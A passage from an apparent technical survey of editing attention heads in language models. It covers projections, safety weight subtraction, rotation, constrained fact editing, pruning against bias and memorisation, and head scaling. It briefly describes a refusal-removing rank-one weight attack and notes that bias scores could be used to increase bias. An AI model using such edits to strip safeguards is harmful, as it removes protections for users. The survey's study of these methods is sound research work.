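Sun and colleagues conclude that the edit lengthens short reasoning without prolonging reasoning that is already long. On GSM8K, the shortest 5% of the 8B model's reasoning grew from 73 to 93 tokens on average. Over all answers, reasoning grew by about 3.5% in the two larger models and shrank by 6.7% in the smallest. The conclusion fits how the projection works, since it removes an edited head's influence on length in both directions.

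These figures come from an early version of the paper. In the version published at EMNLP in November 2025, Sun and colleagues report editing about 4% of heads and 0.2% of the parameters, with gains of 6.39% on short answers and 3.34% overall. Their project page also lists 4% of heads, but 0.1% of parameters. The 0.2% fits better, because 4% of the heads in the 8B model is about 41 heads, whose output slices hold 21.5 million weights, or 0.27% of the total. The 2% of heads reported in the early version is about 20 heads, whose output slices hold 0.13% of the weights.

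ThinkEdit tests its edited models only on mathematics, so it doesn't measure whether the edit harms general ability. It reports no results for perplexity, programming, factual knowledge or ordinary conversation, where a user may well want a short answer. It also compares the edited models only with the originals, without trying the projection on randomly chosen heads or with a random direction. It does show that a projection on a few dozen heads can improve the behaviour it targets without harming closely related skills.

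### Subtracting a harmful model's weight change

A projection needs a single direction that captures the unwanted behaviour. An alternative is to train a copy of the model to show the behaviour, measure how its weights change, and move the original weights the opposite way. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *Soteria*, did this at selected heads to reduce harmful answers in twelve languages. They fine-tuned a copy on harmful questions with harmful answers, then edited the output slices of the chosen heads:

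$$W_O^h \leftarrow W_O^h - \lambda\,\left(W_{O,\text{harm}}^h - W_O^h\right)$$

All other weights keep their original values. The change to a slice can have any rank up to 128, the number of its rows, so it is low-rank only compared with the full matrix. Unlike the projection, this method relies on the assumption that reversing a weight change reverses its effect. That is roughly true for small changes, but it may not hold for larger ones because the layers after the edit are not linear.

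To choose heads, Banerjee and colleagues gave the model prompts, translated into the language in question, that contained several solved examples of a simple task, such as finding a word's opposite or a country's capital. They recorded each head's average output. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, replaced one head's output with its stored average, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became.

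This selection step identifies heads that help the model do tasks in a given language. It does not use harmful content, although Banerjee and colleagues describe the selected heads as those most responsible for it. Harmful content affects the method only through the weight change that they subtract.

The edit also affects many more heads than its headline figure of about 3% of parameters suggests. Unsafe answers were most frequent with 25% of heads edited, noticeably less frequent with 50%, and fell little further above that. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, half the heads is 512, and their output slices hold 268 million weights, or 3.4% of the total.

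Banerjee's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, includes this work and adds a comparison with randomly chosen heads. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from MultiJail, a multilingual test set, that received an unsafe answer according to GPT-4o. It groups the languages by how much text exists for training.

| Model and languages | Original | Random heads | Chosen heads |
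|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, high-resource | 42 | 32 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mid-resource | 44 | 29 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, low-resource | 39 | 34 | 23 |
| Qwen2-7B, high-resource | 24 | 21 | 11 |
| Qwen2-7B, mid-resource | 22 | 20 | 11 |
| Qwen2-7B, low-resource | 30 | 29 | 24 |

Banerjee calls the improvement from random heads marginal. That is fair for Qwen, but in Llama random heads achieved about half of the total reduction and three quarters of the reduction in the mid-resource languages. On a second test set, random and chosen heads did equally well for Qwen in the mid- and low-resource languages.

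The control is hard to interpret because the edit covers half the heads. If Banerjee's control edited equally many random heads, about 256 of those 512 would also have been on the chosen list. The random edit could have worked through those heads, or the subtraction could work at almost any head. Editing only heads outside the chosen half would separate the two explanations.

Banerjee and colleagues also compared the head-level edit with one that changes roughly the same number of weights. They subtracted only the largest 3% of the harmful model's weight changes, wherever in the network they were. On MultiJail's high-resource languages, Llama then gave unsafe answers to 30–35% of requests, compared with 15–20% after the head-level edit. Restricting the subtraction to head outputs therefore led to fewer unsafe answers than choosing the weights that training had changed most.

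Measured general capability barely changed. Llama's score on MMLU went from 73 to 72.9 and its score on TruthfulQA stayed at 44.14, while neither of Qwen's scores changed. These benchmarks test knowledge and truthfulness in English, so they would not show whether a model had started to refuse harmless requests or write worse Tamil. Worse Tamil is a real concern because the method selects heads that help with tasks in each language.

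A variant edits the same heads for every language, choosing those that rank highly in at least 75% of the languages. In Llama, this reduced unsafe answers on MultiJail from 43% to 26% in English and from 51% to 20% in Chinese. On the second test set, however, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini became less safe in five of the twelve languages, with unsafe answers rising from 5% to 16% in Thai and from 12% to 18% in Telugu. Banerjee and colleagues include these increases in their table but describe the reductions as consistent.

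The edited Llama was also tested against an attack that itself uses a rank-one weight change, which removes the direction behind the model's refusals. After the attack, the edited model gave unsafe answers to 29% of MultiJail requests in high-resource languages, compared with 49% for the original model. Anyone with access to the weights can use a projection to remove a safeguard as easily as a fault.

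### Rotating a head's output

Singh, Dutta and Chakraborty (2024), in *Mechanistic Behavior Editing of Language Models*, argue against removing anything from a head. A model has far more associations between words than it has heads, so each head must hold many of them at once, and weakening it to suppress one association weakens the rest. Their method, TaRot, rotates the head's output instead:

$$z_h \leftarrow z_h R_h$$

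The matrix $R_h$ groups the entries of $z_h$ into pairs and turns each pair by its own angle $\theta$. A pair $(x, y)$ becomes

$$(x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta,\; x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta)$$

which has the same length. The head therefore writes with its original strength before the output matrix, and reversing the rotation would recover the original output. Multiplying $R_h$ into $W_O^h$ makes the edit permanent. The weight change can have full rank within the slice, although only 64 angles define it for a head of size 128. A general rotation in 128 dimensions has 8,128 angles, so TaRot can reach only a small family of rotations, which depends on how the entries happen to be paired.

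TaRot rotates every head in the first half of the layers, where earlier work had located associations from pretraining. Llama-3-8B has 32,768 of these rotation angles, which Singh and colleagues tuned on 6 to 20 labelled examples per task using Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model to the scores of past attempts and uses it to choose the next attempt.

They compared TaRot with rescaling, a form of soft pruning, and tuned the scaling factors in the same way. The table shows the average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, over five tasks without examples in the prompt:

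| Model | Original | Rescaled heads | Rotated heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.482 | 0.468 | 0.604 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.608 | 0.571 | 0.624 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.521 | 0.557 | 0.599 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.520 | 0.439 | 0.668 |

Rotation improved all four averages, while rescaling lowered three of them. Singh and colleagues take this as support for their view that heads hold many associations at once. Some of the gain may also come from trying many mild changes and keeping one that suited the examples, since the 150 rounds of optimisation for each task were too few to explore 32,768 angles in detail. Rotations by random angles of similar size would test this.

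On two writing tasks, rescaling usually changed the behaviour more than rotation did, but usually left the text less fluent. In Qwen2-1.5B, rescaling lowered the toxicity score from 4.50 to 2.29, but GPT-4 rated fluency at only 1.27 out of 5. Rotation lowered toxicity only to 4.01, with a fluency of 4.56. In Llama-3-8B, however, rescaled heads gave both less toxic and more fluent text than rotated ones. Singh and colleagues give no fluency ratings for the unedited models, so their results don't show how much either edit reduced fluency. They also tested each rotation only on the task they had tuned it for.

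### Keeping an edit away from protected inputs

The edits described so far have no built-in protection for other abilities. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds such protection to methods that insert facts into the MLPs. Its constraint is also a projection, but it acts on the input side of the matrix.

Write the inputs that a matrix $W$ receives on texts to be protected as the rows of $K_0$. Adding a change $\Delta$ to $W$ leaves the outputs on those texts the same if $K_0 \Delta = 0$. To guarantee this, Fang and colleagues compute $K_0^\top K_0$, which records how much the protected inputs vary in each direction, and keep only the directions in which they hardly vary at all. If the columns of $\hat U$ are those directions, then

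$$P = \hat U \hat U^\top, \qquad K_0 P \approx 0, \qquad K_0 (W + P\Delta) \approx K_0 W$$

Suppose, with the numbers from the first example, that the only protected input is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and one column of the proposed change is (1, 2, 3). The projection turns the column into (−0.32, 0.24, 3), whose dot product with the protected input is zero. The input (0, 0, 1) still receives the full change of 3.

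ThinkEdit's projection restricts what a head can write, while this one restricts which inputs the edit can affect. To find the edit itself, Fang and colleagues minimise

$$\lVert K_1 (W + P\Delta) - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert P\Delta \rVert^2$$

where the rows of $K_1$ and $V_1$ are the inputs for the new facts and the outputs they should produce. A further term protects facts inserted by earlier edits. They estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 facts taken from Wikipedia and treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures the variation along it, is below 0.01.

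The AlphaEdit paper tested the constraint with 2,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B. The model then gave the new answer in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT, which AlphaEdit builds on. A measure of fluency fell only from 635 to 622, while MEMIT lowered it to 437. But the score for leaving related facts unchanged fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, which is better than MEMIT's 51.6% but far from full protection. The guarantee covers only one matrix and the inputs sampled for $K_0$, and the cutoff makes it approximate.

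Fang and colleagues edited MLP output matrices. The constraint may be harder to use on a single attention head, because it needs input directions that ordinary text leaves unused, and a head has far fewer inputs. In Llama-3-8B, an MLP's output matrix has 14,336 inputs, while one head's slice of the attention output matrix has 128. If the protected texts use all 128 directions, then $P$ is zero and no edit is possible. Letting the change span all heads in a layer raises the number of inputs to 4,096, but the edit is then no longer limited to chosen heads.

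### Why adding content is harder than removing it

A projection on a head works regardless of where the head attends. At position $t$, the head writes a weighted average over earlier positions:

$$z_{h,t} W_O^h = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, x_s W_V^h W_O^h$$

If no term in the attention-weighted average has a component along $u$, the average has none either, whatever the weights. An editor removing a direction can therefore ignore the queries and keys.

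Adding content offers no such shortcut, because the effect depends on how much attention the head gives the edited word. Suppose an editor changes the values so that a particular name contributes 10 units along a new direction. If the head gives that name 90% of its attention, the name adds 9 units to the head's output. If the head gives it 5%, the name adds only half a unit, mixed with whatever the head collects from other words. To make the effect reliable, the editor must also change the queries and keys so that the head attends more to the name. Because the attention weights must sum to one, this leaves less attention for other words.

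An MLP unit avoids both problems. It compares the stream at a single position with a fixed pattern, and its activation function keeps the output near zero when the match is poor. It can therefore store one association with little effect elsewhere. A head has no such threshold, so it still writes to the stream when nothing relevant is present.

In 2021, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues introduced MEND, which trains small networks to turn the gradient from one corrected example into a weight edit. Consistent with this account, edits to the attention matrices did worse than edits to the MLPs. The task was to insert corrected answers, so the result is little evidence about removing a direction from a head.

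Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, divided the work between attention heads and MLPs. He trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and inserted an association it lacked into one spare MLP unit, taking both the pattern and the output from the existing weights. This moved the intended word from 578th to first among the model's predictions and increased the loss on held-out text by 0.25%. Using a standard rank-one update to the MLP to bring a word into just the top ten increased the loss 40 times as much. One likely reason is that a rank-one update adds $(x \cdot k)\,v$ for every input $x$, where $k$ is the stored pattern and $v$ is the new output, so any partial match has some effect. A separate unit's activation function suppresses weak matches.

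Oskin also used attention to make an edit depend on an earlier word. He installed a head that marks a chosen token and, two layers above it, an MLP unit that responds to the mark. The edit then took effect only where the token had occurred earlier in the text. The head only has to carry a signal between positions, and the MLP unit responds only if that signal is strong enough.

The depth of an edit also affects how much of it survives to the output. In Oskin's model, only 10% of what an edit wrote before the second layer still pointed in its original direction at the output, compared with up to 80% for edits in the last third of the network. The same projection could therefore have different effects at different depths, though this measurement comes from a model with only 12 layers.

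## Removing heads

Engineers usually remove heads, which they call pruning, to make a model smaller or faster, so they look for heads that contribute little. Someone who wants to change a behaviour needs heads that contribute to that behaviour and to little else. If $S$ is the set of removed heads and $B(S)$ measures the unwanted behaviour afterwards, the task is

$$\min_{S}\; B(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{PPL}(S) \le r \cdot \mathrm{PPL}(\emptyset)$$

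where $r$ sets the tolerated rise in perplexity, for example 1.05 for a rise of 5%. A model with $N$ heads has $2^N$ possible sets. That is about $2 \times 10^{43}$ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and about $10^{308}$ for the 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B. Nobody can test them all, so every method needs a shortcut.

### Scoring bias and perplexity separately

Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, reduced the problem to two scores per head. The behaviour they wanted to reduce was social bias. They gave a model prompts that mention a social group, such as "I'm a trans girl", let it continue the text, and had a classifier rate the toxicity of the continuation from 0 to 1. If $T_g$ is the average toxicity for group $g$ and $\bar T$ is the average over all groups, the bias is essentially

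$$\mathrm{bias} = \sum_{g} \left| T_g - \bar T \right|$$

If two groups score 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.7 and the bias is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The measure compares groups only with each other, so a model scores zero if it is equally abusive about everyone or writes harmless nonsense about everyone.

They then removed each head in turn from the full model $M$ and recorded two differences:

$$z_{\text{bias}}(h) = \mathrm{bias}(M) - \mathrm{bias}(M \setminus h), \qquad z_{\text{ppl}}(h) = \mathrm{PPL}(M) - \mathrm{PPL}(M \setminus h)$$

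A positive $z_{\text{bias}}$ means that the model is less biased without the head. A strongly negative $z_{\text{ppl}}$ means that the model predicts text much worse without it. The selection has two steps:

1. Rank all heads by $z_{\text{ppl}}$, measured on a set of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-2, and protect the share $\gamma$ that the model needs most.
2. Rank the remaining heads by $z_{\text{bias}}$ and remove those with the highest scores, up to a chosen share $\alpha$ of all heads.

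Protecting 30% of heads gave the best balance in five of the six models tested, and 60% in the other. The method lowered gender bias by 19% in DistilGPT-2, 19.5% in GPT-2, 39.5% and 34.7% in two sizes of GPT-Neo, 23% in GPT-J and 8% in Llama-2-7B, the largest of the six. Removing heads by their bias score alone usually reduced bias further, but often raised perplexity to an unacceptable level. Ranking heads by perplexity alone kept the models fluent but did not consistently make them fairer, and removing random heads often made a model collapse.

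In the three smallest models, removing heads selected for gender bias also reduced bias based on race, nationality and sexual orientation. Bias based on religion fell in two of them and rose slightly in DistilGPT-2, where gender bias and religious bias depended on different heads.

Zayed and colleagues warn that someone could use the scores to increase bias by removing the heads that counteract it. They also caution that the toxicity classifier may itself be biased.

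### Searching over combinations of heads

The two scores describe heads removed one at a time. Zayed and colleagues acknowledge that removing several heads together does not have the sum of their individual effects, for the reasons given in the section on finding heads. Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, instead evaluate whole sets, using a cost that combines both aims:

$$C(S) = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{bias}(S) + (1 - \epsilon) \cdot \mathrm{PPL}(S)$$

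They scale both quantities to lie between 0 and 1, and a larger $\epsilon$ gives more weight to bias. To look for a set with a low cost, they use simulated annealing, a randomised search that works as follows:

1. Start from a random set of removed heads.
2. Switch one random head on or off and compute the new cost.
3. If the cost has fallen, keep the change. If it has risen by $\Delta C$, keep the change with probability $e^{-\Delta C / T}$.
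4. Lower the temperature $T$ a little and repeat from step 2.

The search keeps a change that worsens the objective by 0.02 about 82% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, but only 14% of the time at 0.01. Keeping such changes early lets the search move on from a set that no single switch can improve but that is still far from the best.

Running this search on a real model would be too slow, because measuring bias and perplexity for one set of heads in Llama-2-7B takes about 13 minutes on one GPU, or about five sets an hour. Dasu and colleagues therefore measured 27,493 random sets and trained two small neural networks on the results, one to predict bias and the other to predict perplexity from which of the model's 1,024 heads are on or off. A prediction takes about a third of a millisecond, which allows roughly 32 million steps in the three hours they gave the search. They then removed the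 chosen heads from the real model and measured its bias and perplexity directly.

Collecting the data and training the networks took about 1,900 GPU-hours for 27,000 samples. Scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B one at a time would take about 220 hours, at 13 minutes per head.

The table gives gender bias and perplexity on WikiText-2 for each model. The last column shows the best result Dasu and colleagues got from removing up to 20% of heads at random.

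| Model | Original | Fairness-aware pruning | Attention Pruning | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.428 / 65.3 | 0.310 / 78.2 | 0.288 / 74.9 | 0.333 / 100.7 |
| GPT-2 | 0.402 / 43.6 | 0.270 / 58.1 | 0.255 / 52.1 | 0.292 / 56.3 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.399 / 35.6 | 0.221 / 47.2 | 0.241 / 41.9 | 0.168 / 54 million |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 0.435 / 17.4 | 0.339 / 19.4 | 0.285 / 18.5 | 0.406 / 17.4 |
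| GPT-J-6B | 0.446 / 11.7 | 0.288 / 13.2 | 0.264 / 13.2 | 0.379 / 14.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.400 / 6.8 | 0.342 / 6.8 | 0.316 / 7.2 | 0.377 / 9.5 |

Attention Pruning reduced bias most in GPT-J, by 40.8%. It did better than fairness-aware pruning on both bias and perplexity in four of the six models, although the two perplexities for GPT-J are almost identical (13.17 and 13.23). In Llama-2-7B, fairness-aware pruning removed less bias but did not raise perplexity. The comparison somewhat disadvantages fairness-aware pruning, because Dasu and colleagues chose the number of heads it removed to minimise bias, regardless of perplexity.

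Removing heads noticeably reduced fluency. Perplexity rose by 6.5% in GPT-Neo-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, 12.6% in GPT-J, and 15% to 20% in the three smallest models.

GPT-Neo-125M has the lowest bias in the table after random head removal, but its perplexity is 54 million and it no longer produces coherent text. Dasu and colleagues point out that meaningless text scores low on bias by default. When they left perplexity out of the search objective, their search also destroyed this model's ability to write, with a bias of 0.196 and a perplexity of 20 million.

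Slightly worse text may also account for some of the improvement in the models that still work. In GPT-2, random removal reached a bias of 0.292 at a perplexity of 56.3, and fairness-aware pruning reached 0.270 at 58.1. The difference in bias is hardly larger than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.018), so selecting heads carefully achieved little more than removing them at random. The larger models give better evidence for selection. In GPT-J, Attention Pruning removed almost three times as much bias as random removal and raised perplexity by half as much.

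### A failed replication

Another method uses the fact that models give fewer biased answers when they reason first. In *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, requesting either a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning. They scored each head separately on fair and unfair answers, then zeroed the heads that ranked high only on the unfair ones. They report that this reduced unfairness by 49.4% for direct answers and 40.3% for reasoned ones, without harming general performance.

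Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, repeated the procedure on the same two models, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two kinds of prompt did produce different answers. Qwen chose one of the two groups in 80% of direct answers but only 22.5% of reasoned ones. But none of the sets of heads Alam tested reduced the rate of unfair answers when removed. Removing one set in Llama seemed to lower the rate by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of the resulting output was too garbled to classify, so Alam excluded that result.

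The test could detect an effect of removing heads. When Alam removed the heads that ranked high only on fair answers, the models reliably stopped refusing to choose between the groups. Removing ten random heads from the same layers gave unfairness rates from 64% to 100%, so a comparison with a single random set, or with the best of several, provides little evidence about whether the selection worked.

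Alam's replication used 60 questions to find the heads, compared with 2,516 in the original, and ran the models at reduced numerical precision. Alam also had to guess how many heads to rank and how to compute part of the score, because Han and colleagues do not specify either. The original heads may therefore have had an effect that Alam's did not. However, when Han and colleagues checked their hypothesis, they measured only the absolute change in unfairness, and they describe that change as an increase, whereas removing biased heads should reduce unfairness.

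To preserve the heads' other functions, *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) proposes removing only a few bias-related directions from the outputs of the top-ranked heads, much like the projection described earlier. With 20 heads edited, the gap between stereotyped and non-stereotyped sentences on a pronoun-resolution test narrowed in all four models, and the language-modelling loss rose by at most 7.2%. Perplexity can rise by a larger percentage because it is exponential in the loss. For a model with a perplexity of 20, a 7.2% higher loss means a perplexity of about 25.

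### Learned gates and verbatim recall

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, found that removing most of a model's heads can stop it from reciting its training text without worsening its perplexity. They give the model the first $k$ tokens of a passage, have it always pick the most likely next token, and count the passage as memorised if the model reproduces the next $k$ tokens exactly.

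They choose the heads by training, with all the model's weights frozen. Each head's output passes through a gate $b_h$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$b_h = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sigma(\alpha_h) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The function $\sigma$ maps the trainable number $\alpha_h$ to a value between 0 and 1. A switch of this kind gives no useful gradient, because a small change in $\alpha_h$ usually leaves $b_h$ the same. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro therefore use the hard switch when running the model and the smooth function $\sigma$ when computing gradients. The training objective is

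$$\max\left(0,\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{gated}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}} - \log r\right) + \lambda \sum_h \sigma(\alpha_h)$$

The first term penalises the gated model if its loss exceeds the original's by more than $\log r$, which corresponds to a perplexity ratio of $r$. Here $r = 1$, so any increase in loss is penalised. The second term pushes every gate to close. All gates start open, and training runs for 1,000 steps on WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia articles.

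Nothing in this objective mentions memorised text. The gates only look for heads that WikiText does not need, and the loss of recall is a side effect. The results for $k = 32$ were:

| | GPT-2-XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 729 of 1,200 | 396 of 1,024 | 374 of 1,024 |
| Perplexity, original | 10.08 | 7.56 | 6.90 |
| Perplexity, gated | 9.16 | 7.32 | 6.73 |
| Perplexity, random heads removed | 146.82 | 18.30 | 17.20 |
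| Passages recalled, original | 5,540 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Passages recalled, gated | 473 | 2,875 | 3,500 |
| Passages recalled, random heads removed | 330 | 4,326 | 4,751 |

In GPT-2-XL, removing 61% of the heads cut recall by 91.5% and lowered perplexity by 0.92. Removing the same number of random heads, averaged over five draws, cut recall about as much but ruined the model's fluency. Since the choice of heads made little difference to recall, this suggests that recitation depends on many heads rather than a small group. Pruning based on LAMBADA instead, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, removed fewer and different heads, and recall again fell substantially.

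Exact recall is also easy to disrupt, because a model that changes one word and recites the rest counts as having forgotten the passage. If the model had an independent 7.4% chance of departing from the original at each of the 32 tokens, it would complete only about 8.5% of the passages, the same share that survived in GPT-2-XL. Longer prompts brought back more text. With 50 tokens of prompt, GPT-2-XL still completed 1,103 of 4,800 passages, or 23%, although it had to get 50 tokens right instead of 32. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro say that the method does not guarantee privacy, because other prompts or sampling methods may still extract the text.

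There is some evidence that the effect is specific to memorised text. Pruning reduced the gap between the logits of GPT-2-XL's two most likely tokens from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorised passages, but only from 2.02 to 1.76 on others. If pruning had made the model worse at everything, the gap on other passages should have shrunk more.

The perplexity result is weaker evidence than it looks that removing heads is harmless. The gates were trained on WikiText, and perplexity was measured on other articles from the same collection. Because GPT-2-XL was trained on web text, using WikiText to choose which of its 1,200 heads to keep adapts it to Wikipedia, which may explain the lower perplexity. The passages it stopped reciting came from web text, so measuring perplexity on web text would show whether the model had become worse at predicting such text in general. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge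 that their two benchmarks may not reflect broader abilities such as factual recall or working with long documents.

One of the controls also seems to contain an error. In the WikiText table, GPT-2-XL recalled 140, 330 and 910 passages at the three prompt lengths after 729 heads were removed at random. The LAMBADA table has the same three numbers, although that control removed 558 heads. Averages over different random draws would almost never match exactly, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying mistake. The Pythia controls differ between the two tables and support the same conclusion.

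### Heads that attend to the first token

An editor can safely remove a head whose output is always close to zero, whatever the target behaviour. Heads that put most of their attention on the first token, the attention sink described earlier, are candidates. Attention weights must sum to one, so when no token is relevant to a head, its attention must still go somewhere, and the first token is always available.

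Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, scored each head by its average attention to the first token and zeroed the output slices of the highest-scoring ones, without retraining. Removed one at a time, these heads had almost no effect on MMLU. Removing 12.5% of heads together lowered the average on eight multiple-choice tests from 64.8% to 64.1% in Gemma-3-4B and from 64.9% to 64.3% in Qwen3-4B. Tests that require the model to write out an answer gave a different picture:

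| Model, 12.5% of heads removed | GSM8K | HumanEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 39.2 → 26.3 | 34.8 → 34.1 | 60.5 → 58.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.5 → 66.7 | 42.7 → 40.2 | 74.7 → 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1 → 44.5 | 36.6 → 32.9 | 70.4 → 63.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.1 → 31.7 | 75.0 → 54.3 | 44.2 → 37.6 |

Removing heads cut Qwen3-4B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by almost two thirds, while its multiple-choice average hardly changed and its perplexity rose from 17.3 to 19.9. A worked solution runs over many tokens, and one wrong step can make the answer wrong. The choice of heads also favoured the multiple-choice tests, because Sok and colleagues scored the heads on MMLU questions at the first step of generation. A head that is idle at that point may be active later in a long calculation. Their method still preserved GSM8K scores much better than two common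 pruning criteria based on the sizes of weights and activations.

Attention to the first token is also an imperfect sign of an idle head. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 scores for detecting such heads in 14 models. For each input, they zeroed the heads that a score marked as inactive, and measured how many they could zero while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. They could zero 4.6% of heads on average using attention to the first token, and 12.2% using the best score for each model. The most reliable score compared the average length of a head's output vector with that of other heads in its layer.

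The difference was largest in the four OLMo-2 models, where first-token attention identified at most 2% of heads and the best score identified 8% to 21%. A head that attends mainly to the first token can still produce useful output from the rest of its attention, and a head that attends widely produces almost no output if the value vectors it combines are small.

These percentages do not apply directly to a permanent edit, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose a new set of heads for every input. They cite earlier work on Llama-2-7B in which removing a head had an effect on computer code but not on Wikipedia text. An editor who zeroes a slice of $W_O$ has to pick heads that are idle on everything the model will be used for.

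Idle heads may also become useful if they are retrained. In the BLOOM models, 31% to 44% of heads attend mostly to the first token. In *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, Schallon (2026) attributes this to how the models encode distance between tokens. Schallon gave such heads in BLOOM-1b7 new random weights and trained only those heads, which raised the number with normal attention patterns from 242 to 379 of 384. Whether the model improved is less clear, because its perplexity on a varied set of prompts rose from 21.5 to 28.8. The perplexity of a version trained on general web text improved from 32.4 to 29.3 on other text of the same kind, but the extra training on such text could explain the gain.

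### Replacing attention with a fixed pattern

An editor can also keep a head while preventing it from choosing where to attend. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, replace a head's attention weights with their average over a set of sample texts:

$$z_{h,t} = \sum_{s \le t} \bar a_{t,s}\, v_s$$

The weight $\bar a_{t,s}$ depends only on the positions $t$ and $s$. The values $v_s$ come from the current text, so the head still moves information between tokens. Mean ablation would instead fix the head's whole output.

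They developed this to reduce the compute needed for training, and chose the heads whose attention varied least between texts. In a model with 124 million parameters, they fixed the attention of half the heads midway through training. Final perplexity was 2.5% higher than with ordinary attention. Removing the same heads instead raised it by 3.0%, and fixing randomly chosen heads, with the same number per layer, raised it by 3.6%. Keeping the fixed values therefore helped, which suggests that a head whose attention can safely be fixed can't necessarily be removed safely. In some comparisons, though, a pruning method that chose its own heads by their gradients did better than either fixing or removing these heads.

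Timing mattered more than whether heads were fixed or removed. Fixing 25% of the heads between a quarter and three fifths of the way through training raised perplexity by about 0.7%, while fixing them after training raised it by 8.2%. Edits to a finished model fall into the second case, because the other heads have no chance to adapt.

Larger models may tolerate the change better. Fixing 10% of the heads in Qwen3-4B, without further training, lowered accuracy on five tasks by 0.37 percentage points on average and 1.13 at worst. Removing heads damaged the same model's mathematics, and finding out whether fixing them avoids this would require comparing the two methods on GSM8K with the same number of heads.

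Li and colleagues did not try using the method to change behaviour. It should suit cases where the problem is what a head attends to, such as the heads in Llama-2-13B that focus on a user's objection. A fixed pattern would stop those heads from singling out the objection, though they would still pass on some of it along with everything else.

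## Turning heads down or up

An editor can weaken or amplify a head instead of removing it, by multiplying its output by a factor $g$. A negative factor reverses the output, so the head suppresses what it used to promote. Since $(g\, z_h)\, W_O^h = z_h\, (g\, W_O^h)$, multiplying the head's slice $W_O^h$ by $g$ once makes the change permanent. LoFiT learns a factor for each entry of $z_h$, but in the experiments below the researchers use a single number, which they choose by trying several.

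### Why half a head is not half the effect

The vector that a head adds to the residual stream is proportional to $g$, but the model's behaviour usually isn't. Suppose a model must choose between answers A and B, and one head adds $3g$ to the logit of A. On a prompt where the rest of the model puts B ahead by 1, A leads by $3g - 1$. On a prompt where the rest of the model puts A ahead by 1, A leads by $3g + 1$.

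| Factor $g$ | Lead of A, first prompt | Lead of A, second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −0.7 | −3.1 | −1.1 |

If the model always gives the likelier answer, halving the head's output changes neither answer. The first flips once $g$ falls below one third. The second stays the same even if the head is removed, and flips only when the head works against A. The share of answers that a given factor changes therefore depends on how many prompts are close to the point where their answer flips.

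Normalisation adds another distortion. Before each block and before the final output, the model rescales the stream to a standard length. If $c$ is the head's contribution and $r$ is everything else, later layers read something close to

$$\frac{r + g\,c}{\lVert r + g\,c \rVert}$$

In the extreme case where $r$ and $c$ are perpendicular and equally long, the part of the result along $c$ is 0.45 at $g = 0.5$, 0.71 at $g = 1$ and 0.89 at $g = 2$. Doubling the head strengthens its signal by only about a quarter and weakens everything else in the stream by more than a third. One head normally supplies far less of the stream than this, so moderate factors do less harm, but large ones can overwhelm the other components. Later heads and MLPs may also compensate for the change, as they do when a head is removed.

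### Memory heads and in-context heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave an early demonstration of scaling. They told a model something false, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked it for the capital of Poland. The model could answer from the prompt (London) or from what it had memorised in training (Warsaw). They made 62,992 such prompts by pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals.

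Yu and colleagues scored all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b by how far each head's output raised the logit of one city above the other. Some heads consistently favoured the memorised city and others the city in the prompt. They called these memory heads and in-context heads. They then tried different scaling factors on 200 prompts and kept the most effective head of each type.

The best factor for the memory head was −0.7. The paper describes this as turning the head down, but a negative factor reverses the sign of the head's output. On the tuning prompts, it switched 86% of the memorised answers to the answer in the prompt. On the full set, answers taken from the prompt rose from 26% to 86%, and memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. Only 43% of the original answers were memorised, so some of the 60-point gain must have come from prompts where the unedited model had named neither city.

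The reversal also nearly eliminated the original model's tendency to rely on memory more often for countries that its training data mentioned frequently. Amplifying the in-context head was less effective. It raised the use of the answer in the prompt by 12 points, but the tendency remained.

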